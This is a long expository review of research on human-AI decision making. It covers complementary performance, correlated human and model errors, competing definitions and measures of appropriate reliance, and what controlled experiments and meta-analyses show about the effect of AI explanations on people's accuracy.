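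The room for improvement also shrinks if advice makes people repeat the model's errors. Without help, people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they chose from Sonnet's top three answers, this fell to 20.6%, even though the answers were in random order and had no confidence scores. People's accuracy rose on the questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, ending at 61.7%.

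Google's Gemini helped in a different way, by splitting each question into parts and filling in most of the answers. People with this help scored 64.5%, two points above people alone and about one point above Gemini alone. That narrowly counts as complementary performance, but these people corrected far fewer of the model's errors than unaided people did. If the person's job is to catch unsafe behaviour that the model misses, this help could make them worse at it despite the higher score. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

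Bansal and colleagues found that advice helped people less when they and the AI tended to fail on the same cases. Advice raised people's accuracy by 20.1% relative to their unaided score on law school admission questions, and by 2.2% on book reviews, where the errors overlapped.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that complementary performance is possible even if the person and the model both do worse on the same type of case, as long as their relative strengths differ enough between types. Suppose half of all scans are clear and half are blurred. The person is wrong on 10% of the clear scans and 20% of the blurred ones, and the model is wrong on 2% and 30%. Both make more errors on blurred scans, and their overall error rates are 15% and 16%. Using the model for clear scans and the person for blurred ones would cut the error rate to 11%.

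Hospitals rarely know how much the errors of clinicians and models overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. It proposes that hospitals audit the errors of both on the same cases, and reports that current standards for clinical AI studies don't appear to require this.

### Correlated forecasts

For forecasts, which can be too high or too low by any amount, researchers measure overlap as a correlation between errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who doesn't know exactly how good the model is. If the model's forecasts contain some information and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction to the person's, a small adjustment based on the model's forecast is guaranteed to help on average. If the errors tend to go in the same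 direction, the guarantee requires

γ < δ × *n*

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. The more the errors have in common, the better the model or the worse the person has to be. A person who knew the exact relationship could benefit from any new information in the model's forecasts. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing how far to trust those forecasts.

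Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.216 for the outcomes of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 for ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The second correlation is so high partly because nobody could predict some of the events. If a person and a model both give an event a 50% chance, they are off by the same amount whatever happens.

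The researchers tried to make the model's errors less like the human forecasters' by changing the prompt, such as asking the model to argue against the usual view. Only one of 12 attempts made the correlation between the errors negative, when the contrarian prompt lowered it to −0.338 on the social science experiments. The model's own forecasts got worse, with the average squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But a cautious combination of human and model forecasts had an error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt and 0.00524 for the human forecasts alone, after a statistical correction. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, the worse predictor gave better advice, though the improvement here was small.

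Asking a second model will probably help less than asking a person. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Shi and colleagues tested people and models on the same questions and found a smaller difference in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors and 0.41 between people's and models' errors.

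### What happens as models get stronger

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out how a stronger model changes the three-way comparison. It assumes that people make a mistake economists call correlation neglect. For example, a radiologist sees a bright line on the meniscus and suspects a tear. The model also predicts a tear, based on the same line. The radiologist treats the prediction as an independent opinion, and so counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

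Write *b* for the background knowledge that everyone has, *h* for the person's own information and *m* for the model's. All three are precisions, which means that a larger number stands for less uncertainty. λ is the share of the model's information that the person already has. The expected squared errors are

- person alone: 1 / (*b* + *h*)
- model alone: 1 / (*b* + *m*)
- assisted person: 1 / *T* + 2λ*m* / *T*², where *T* = *b* + *h* + *m*

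The last term is the penalty for overlap. With *b* and *h* both set to 1 and λ to two-thirds, the errors come out like this:

| Model's information (*m*) | Person alone | Model alone | Assisted person | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Assisted person |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | Model alone |

A weak model makes the person's decisions slightly worse, a model about as good as the person produces complementary performance, and a stronger model does better alone than with the person. In this example, complementary performance occurs only when *m* is between 0.67 and 1.11. It occurs at any *m* up to 1.55 if the overlap is 45%, and never occurs if the overlap is above 75%.

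According to the formulas, a model that keeps improving will eventually outperform the person it assists, unless people learn to use its advice better. Someone who combined the information perfectly would always add something, however strong the model became. The analysis also assumes that the overlap stays the same as models improve, which is plausible only while models keep using the same kinds of information. If a knee model also received the referral letter as input, it would have the information about the old repair, and the radiologist would have less to add.

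Advice can also stop helping as people gain experience. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes people who checked factual claims in several rounds. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice, and the help that had worked best earlier then made no significant difference. A rule that used confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the people's majority answer still reached 90.3%. The people and the AI evidently still made different errors, although the advice no longer helped people avoid their own. A hospital that finds complementary performance would need to repeat the test after a software update and after its staff have gained experience.

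### When accuracy is not the main concern

The law may not allow a hospital to use the model alone. If a radiologist has to make the diagnosis, the model's 80% accuracy isn't an available option, and the relevant comparison is between the radiologist's 77% with advice and 76% without it. Complementary performance would then be the wrong test, because a useful tool would fail it just because the assisted radiologist is less accurate than a model that the hospital can't use alone.

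A comparison with the model alone is still useful, because it shows how much accuracy is lost when a person makes the final decision. In the knee study, assisted readers got 46 fewer of the 1,548 readings right than the model alone did, or about three in every 100. Legislators may well think that accountability is worth this loss, but they need the measurement to weigh one against the other.

The override count is also relevant to whether the legal safeguard works. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a person to be able to override the system, not just be present. If most overrides are wrong, that power may not be protecting patients, unless the few correct ones prevent the most serious errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that, for real oversight, an organisation should make sure overseers know they may overrule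 the system, train them on cases where it is wrong, and ensure that slowing things down doesn't harm their careers. A hospital can check these conditions directly, regardless of its accuracy figures.

Ferrario and colleagues object to treating complementary performance as a gold standard in any setting, because it is purely relative. On yes-or-no questions, a person who is right 40% of the time and a model that is right 45% of the time would achieve it by scoring 48% together, which is worse than tossing a coin. A person assisted by a perfect model could never achieve it, although simply following the model would be very reliable.

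An overall gain can also hide worse decisions for one group of people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score made people's decisions no more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. Researchers can partly address this problem by making the three-way comparison separately for each group. They can also make the same comparison using, instead of accuracy, a payoff that counts a missed tear more heavily than a false alarm.

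Time is harder to include because it has different units. Ferrario and colleagues propose a net gain:

net gain = Δ − λ*c*

Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better of the person and the model, and *c* is the time or other resources that working together adds. λ, which has a new meaning here, is the smallest improvement that the institution requires for each unit of *c*. In the colorectal study, advice prevented about 3.4 errors per 100 videos compared with the clinicians alone. Suppose it added 30 seconds to each video, or 50 minutes per 100. A clinic that wants at least one error prevented for every 20 extra minutes would require 2.5 prevented errors, so the net gain is 0.9. A busier clinic that wants one for every 10 minutes would require 5, so the net gain is −1.6. If the model were the better of the two, *c* would have to include all the time the clinician spends on the case,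 since the alternative would be to use the model alone.

Because such a formula can't capture accountability, Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside staff training, checks after software updates and clear responsibility for errors. They advise regulators not to make complementary performance a legal requirement, because developers would then aim to pass a yes-or-no test and could neglect the rest.

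## Measuring whether people follow advice when they should

A hospital that wants its doctors to make better use of a model has to know whether they follow the model's advice too often, too rarely or for the wrong patients. Researchers call the goal "appropriate reliance", but they define it in several ways, and the same doctors can seem to rely on the model too much by one definition and too little by another.

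### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

The most common definition of appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

In the Italian knee study, the model was right in 1,242 readings, and the radiologists' final answers agreed with it in 993 of them, or 80%. It was wrong in 306 readings, and the radiologists rejected its answer in 203, or 66%. They accepted about a third of the wrong advice and rejected a fifth of the right advice, so over-reliance looks like the larger problem.

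But these figures include readings where the radiologist and the model agreed from the start. In 82 of the 103 readings where radiologists "accepted" wrong advice, they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so it didn't mislead them.

Some studies combine how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice into one score, which can rise even if people get no better at recognising wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People followed the model more, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score.

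### Two rates for disagreements

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only cases where the person's first answer differs from the model's. They define two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where only the model was right, the share in which the person switched to its answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where only the person was right, the share in which the person kept their answer.

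Ideally, both would be 100%. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, calculated them for 46 physicians who answered questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could change their answers. The table compares these physicians with the knee radiologists.

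| | Only the model right | Switched to the model's answer | Only the person right | Kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 284 | 46 (16%) | 223 | 202 (91%) |
| Skin disease questions | 171 | 110 (64%) | 48 | 31 (65%) |

For the radiologists, this reverses the earlier conclusion, and under-reliance now looks like the larger problem.

Both of the physicians' rates were near 65%, but the counts imply that the language model alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the physicians with its help. Cases where only the model was right were more than three times as common as cases where only the physician was, so the physicians failed to take right advice 61 times and resisted wrong advice only 31 times. The two rates don't show this imbalance because each is a percentage of a different number of cases. They also average over very different situations.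 Chanda and colleagues found that physicians were much worse at resisting wrong answers that seemed to have good citations.

Schemmer and colleagues deal with the unequal numbers by calling reliance appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either alone. The radiologists' reliance was not appropriate by that standard, because the model alone did better than the radiologists did with its advice.

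A high rate of resisting wrong advice can also be misleading by itself. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who got advice without explanations kept 72% of their right answers when the model was wrong, and the researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people kept 70% of their wrong answers when the model was right. They seem to have kept about seven in ten of their answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

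*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. When the model disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they missed about two-thirds of the chances to correct a mistake.

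To calculate either rate, researchers need to know what the person answered before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer first made people less willing to switch, which would have lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment. In many real jobs, people see the advice from the start and nobody records a first answer.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the common definition, ten used the two rates, and two classified the technology's influence on each decision as beneficial or harmful. "Over-reliance" may therefore mean different things in different studies.

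### Judging a decision by how it turns out

Fok and Weld object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, which they call outcome-graded reliance. They imagine two identical loan applications. The model predicts that both applicants will repay, and the loan officer approves both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the common outcome-graded definition, the officer relied appropriately on the model in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, though the officer had no way to tell the applications apart.

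The problem remains with more cases. Suppose there are 100 such applications and 90 of the borrowers repay. An officer who approves all of them accepts all the right advice but rejects none of the wrong advice. That looks like serious over-reliance, even though nobody could have picked out the ten who would default.

In another of their examples, a person is right 60% of the time and a model is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the model is sensible, even on the rare occasion when the model is wrong.

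Fok and Weld also show that people can rely on a model almost perfectly and still make poor decisions. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see exactly when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and use their own judgement in the rest:

- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82
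- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Avery and Blake both accept all the right advice and reject almost all the wrong advice, but Avery's decisions are right 82% of the time and Blake's 55%. This is a good reason not to use reliance as a measure of decision quality. It is a weaker reason not to measure reliance at all, because Avery and Blake use the advice equally well and differ only in how good they are at the task.

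Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance. People rely appropriately if they follow the model when it can be expected to do better than they would, and decide for themselves otherwise. By this standard, the loan officer would get the same grade for both applications.

How well a person can be expected to decide with a model's advice depends on what they know. Someone who knows only how accurate they and the model are overall should always go with the more accurate one, so they can't do better than both. Someone who also looks at the case can do better, like an experienced photographer who overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The recommendation itself can also help a person decide whether to follow it. If a model rarely reports a tear that isn't there, a radiologist might accept "tear" and look closely at every "no tear". Fok and Weld think an explanation seldom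 helps further unless it lets the person check the answer.

Judging a decision by what the person should have expected is fairer than judging it by the outcome, but harder. A researcher can look up whether a borrower defaulted, but has to estimate what a loan officer should have expected. People can also misjudge how good they are compared with the model, so a strategy that seems sensible to them may make their decisions worse.

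### How often, and on which cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. It starts from a contradiction in the common definition of appropriate reliance. If people assisted by a model do better than people alone but worse than the model, they would have gained by following it more, which suggests under-reliance. Yet when researchers examine each mistake, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

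Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the model from which cases they follow it on. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model. Then they compare four average scores:

- The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always using the same party, whichever does better overall.
- The rational benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff.
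- The constrained benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the score of an ideal decision maker who must follow the model exactly as often as the real person did, but chooses the best cases for it.
- The behavioural score, *B*, is what the real person achieves.

The gap *R* − *R*₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case, and it serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

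discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose a radiologist and a model disagree about ten patients' knees. The model is right about the seven patients who have never had knee surgery, and the radiologist is right about the three who have an old repair, which is noted in their referral letters. Always following the model gives seven right answers and never following it gives three, so the baseline is the better of the two, seven. An ideal decision maker would read the letters, follow the model only on the seven patients without surgery, and get all ten right. The gap between the baseline and the ideal is three answers.

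| Decision maker | Follows model: no surgery (7) | Follows model: old repair (3) | Right answers | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Ideal rate, wrong cases | 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Too seldom, some wrong cases | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.67 |

The radiologist in the third row follows the model in seven disagreements out of ten, as often as the ideal decision maker, but gets only six of the ten right. Following the model every time would have been better. The main problem is that this radiologist doesn't use the letters to decide when to trust the model, and advice to trust it more or less would not address that.

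Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate how much a person's accuracy can depend on which recommendations they follow. They count every recommendation on a yes-or-no task, including those the person would have agreed with anyway, so people don't have to give an answer before seeing the recommendation. If a model is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven, the person can be right in four to ten cases. Someone who picks the seven at random will be right 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% for someone who always follows the model, so a person who has no idea when the model is wrong does best by always following it.

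Schoeffer and colleagues also show why a designer can't tell from accuracy alone how an explanation works. Suppose people choose between two options with advice from a model that is right 70% of the time. If they follow it at random half the time, they are right 50% of the time. With one explanation, they follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With another, they follow 90% and reject only correct ones. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. The designer would want to build on the first explanation by encouraging people to follow the model more, but the second hasn't helped them recognize the model's mistakes.

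### What the two losses showed in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. In the study of fake hotel reviews where the model was right 87% of the time, the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from people's own answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and models can complement each other.

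In Bansal and colleagues' study, people answering law school admission questions achieved complementary performance but realised only a small part of the possible gain. The researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the model more often than was ideal, but found that nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions rather than from following it too often. A general warning to be more sceptical would therefore have done little good. People needed help recognising which questions the model was likely to get wrong.

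In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the model's followed the model at a better rate (a lower reliance loss) but were no better at choosing when to follow it (a slightly higher discrimination loss).

The size of these losses depends on how well an ideal decision maker could do. Guo and colleagues later grouped similar cases for the X-rays, but they didn't in their main analysis, so their ideal decision maker performs better than anyone could. This benchmark relies on the hindsight that Fok and Weld objected to, and it probably overstates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped the cases.

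The framework also assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the model's. It doesn't yet cover estimates such as an apartment's price, where people often settle on a number in between.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Reliance is a behavior, distinct from the attitude of trust. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore not a measure of whether they follow its advice when they should, although it is much easier to do.

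In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated themselves as more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence gave lower ratings, so a low rating may partly reflect careful checking.

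Trust ratings and behaviour can even go in opposite directions. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who relied on AI more than on human experts, even though they said they trusted it less because it made up facts and was weak at mathematics. Social barriers to approaching an expert seem to be part of the reason.

At best, trust ratings can predict how often people follow a model, not whether they do so when they should. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the model more were slightly more likely to switch to its right answers, but also slightly more likely to give up their own right answers when it was wrong. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, notes that a three-question trust scale predicts people's intention to rely on a system, but that a high or low score can't show whether their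 judgement is good. To find that out, a researcher would have to check whether people's trust changes when they see evidence of how well the system performs.

### Guessing what the model will say

Another common shortcut is to show people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. This is a reasonable way to test whether they understand the model, but the apartment experiments suggested that understanding a model doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

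Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the shortcut in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw 24 photos of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants saw each kind of explanation for half of the photos.

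In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the other, people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's decision: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Guessing the AI's decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
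| Own decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People caught clearly more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates than when they saw ingredient lists. A designer who looked only at the number of correct guesses would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation were equally good. Trust ratings from the decision task would have misled the designer too, because people rated the ingredient lists higher. Most of them also said they preferred the lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

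The researchers' explanation is that people who have to guess the AI's decision must study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip the explanation and take the recommendation. Participants found ingredient lists more tiring to work through in the guessing task, and may not have bothered with them when they had the choice.

Even watching people closely may change how they behave. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 of them preferred the similar plates, like most people in the guessing task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

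## What explanations did in controlled experiments

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers count how many correct answers people give with explanations and without them. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports one of the first large experiments of this kind.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

The experiment used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the rest. A simple model gave each word a weight and added up the weights. After training on 80% of the reviews, it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

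Each participant saw three training examples, then judged whether each of 20 reviews was genuine or fake, earning a bonus for every correct answer. Some groups saw an explanation but not the model's answer. The software either coloured the ten words with the largest weights or showed two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. These explanations raised accuracy only slightly above the 51.1% that people achieved without help. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake training example and looked for the same pattern in other reviews.

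Other groups also saw the model's answer:

| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and the ten most important words, coloured | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Telling people the model's accuracy in one sentence helped about as much as the best explanation. Bansal and colleagues later included the 74.6% result in a table of experiments on explanations, although the people who achieved it saw no explanation.

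The coloured words seem to have helped mainly by making people agree with the model more often. People who saw them followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. Following an 87% accurate model on a random 78.7% of reviews, and going against it on the rest, would give the right answer 71.2% of the time. The participants were right 72.5% of the time, so they were barely better than chance at choosing which of the model's answers to reject.

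Lai and Tan also coloured words at random for one group. These people followed the model on 73.4% of reviews, significantly more often than people who saw the answer alone. The researchers falsely told other groups that the model was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although its answers were unchanged. Even the people who read "50%" followed the model more than people who read nothing about its accuracy. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers added that 50% means "correct 5 out of 10 times". Apparently many participants took any extra detail as a reason to trust the model, even a detail that should have lowered that trust.

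### An AI no better than the people

The hotel model was far more accurate than the people it advised, whereas Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

The study had 1,626 online participants, who each did one of three tasks. They judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for 50 Amazon book reviews, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. In pilot tests, people working without the AI scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on law. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI. On every task, participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

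The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, which is more informative than the bare answer in the hotel experiment. The other groups saw the same answer and score with one of these explanations:

- **Top-1** supported only the AI's answer. For reviews, the method LIME picked out the words that counted most towards it.
- **Top-2** also supported the second most likely answer, in another colour.
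- **Adaptive** supported only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and both answers when it was low.
- **Expert** explanations came from one of the researchers, who chose a convincing phrase from the review for each side.

No software could produce usable explanations for the law questions, so people wrote all of them. The preparation book explained why the right answers were right, and a researcher shortened each explanation to at most two sentences. For the wrong answers, the researcher made up supporting arguments in the same style.

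Every group that got advice did better than both the AI alone and unaided people on all three tasks. But no type of explanation significantly improved performance over showing only the AI's answer and confidence score. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% with top-1 explanations.

On beer reviews and law questions, top-1 explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on its right answers makes up for a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. An explanation can therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged while making people much worse at catching the AI's errors, even though institutions often want a person to decide so that those errors are caught.

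Book reviews were an exception, with people who saw top-1 explanations doing 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes on this task were easy to spot, and the researchers suspect that participants saw a few obvious ones and learned to be careful. Among participants whose comments were sampled, 30% on the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions.

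### Why the adaptive explanations didn't help

Adaptive explanations were meant to keep the benefit of explanations when the AI was right and avoid their harm when it was wrong. The software switched to two-sided explanations when the AI's confidence fell below its median, which was about 89% on both review tasks. The median was a sensible threshold because the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above it and 18 of the 25 below it.

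People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Bansal and colleagues offer two reasons. People still had to notice the AI's rare high-confidence mistakes, even though the explanation gave them only one side. And when the AI was unsure, people who doubted its answer still had to work out the right one. The AI was also right on 72% of the low-confidence reviews, so disagreeing with it more often would lower the accuracy of anyone who couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

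Replacing LIME's highlights with the expert's made no significant difference to accuracy. On beer reviews, however, 70% of participants with adaptive expert explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those with only a confidence score.

Both experiments used models that are now outdated. The hotel model only counted words, and Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Current models do far better on law school questions, so a researcher who wanted an AI about as accurate as people would need a harder test today.

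### What the reanalyses added

In their work on the value of explanations, Guo and colleagues asked how much an ideal decision maker could learn from each explanation beyond what people's own decisions already contained. For the beer and book reviews, this was almost nothing, except with the top-1 explanation on book reviews. Most people can see that a beer review is negative without help, so highlighting the negative words adds little. The measured effects were correspondingly small, from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. The researchers could have predicted this from a pilot in which people made decisions without explanations.

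Hotel reviews were different, because people were bad at the task and had much more to gain. Their decisions without explanations contained only about a fifth of the useful information in the reviews. Guo and colleagues estimated how much each explanation raised accuracy:

| Explanation in the hotel task | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured words, chosen by their weight | 10 | 7 to 13 |
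| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Coloured words, chosen at random | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Random colouring carries no information about the review or the model, yet it produced a gain of 7 points, compared with 10 for the real explanation. The remaining 3 points or so could be due to which words were coloured, but the intervals overlap. Without the random group, an experimenter might easily have attributed all 10 points to the explanation.

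On the law questions, the main loss came from following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues found that no explanation significantly reduced this loss.

How the explanations were made probably accounts for much of this. Each answer, right or wrong, came with a short, confident argument. Readers could tell right answers from wrong ones only by finding the flaw in the argument, which is roughly the task in an LSAT question itself. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show when the AI tends to be right, instead of describing how it reached its answer.

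In the hotel task, the same reanalysis found that people who saw the model's accuracy and people who saw the coloured words had similarly small losses from following the model too often or too seldom, but those who saw the accuracy figure were better at choosing when to follow the model. Perhaps people who know that a model is right 87% of the time go against it only when they feel most sure, which would explain how a figure that never changes could help with individual cases.

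### Three meta-analyses

Two experiments can't show how explanations work in general, so researchers use meta-analyses to combine the results of many, usually after converting them to a common scale. The three meta-analyses discussed here use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Unaided people's scores on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so a *g* of 0.5 would mean a difference of 4.5 points, and a *g* of 0.1 a difference of just under one point.

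*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same experiments and noted which ones told participants the right answer after each case. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which different groups of people classified cases with or without explanations.

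| Meta-analysis | Who did better or worse than whom | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Assisted person, compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Assisted person, compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Haag | Person with explained advice, compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Person with explained advice, compared with unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
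| Berger and colleagues | Assisted person, compared with the better of person and AI: explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Berger and colleagues | The same comparison: explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

These figures seem to conflict mostly because they come from different comparisons. In the hotel experiment, people who saw the model's answer with coloured words scored 21 points higher than people without help, 11 points higher than people who saw only the answer, and 14 points lower than the model alone. Depending on the comparison, the same result could accurately be called a large success, a modest success or a failure.

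Two of the meta-analyses made nearly the same comparison, between people given advice and people given no help. Both found that advice clearly helps, by roughly similar amounts (0.64 and 0.52). Haag's 0.09 is the only figure in the table that isolates what the explanation adds.

### When the person is better than the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues found that how well assisted people performed depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, assisted people did better than both people alone and the AI alone, with a *g* of 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was more accurate, assisted people did worse than the AI alone, by a *g* of 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71).

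One group of experimenters had used the same design for several tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Assisted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible reason, based on the clinical studies discussed earlier, is that a weaker model is easier to overrule correctly.

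Results didn't differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations, or between those with and without confidence scores. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might put less effort into both. But the comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed greatly in their tasks, participants and software, so it could easily miss an effect as small as the one Haag found.

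The average of −0.23 also depends on what researchers chose to study. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. For tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was 0.19, but it came from only 34 results and its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48.

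### How much the explanation itself adds

Haag compared explained with unexplained advice across 7,706 participants. The effect of 0.09 was statistically significant, but it was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. Haag rated this risk for each study, considering problems such as poorly described random assignment or dropping participants after the fact. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

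The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The last two estimates are very uncertain.

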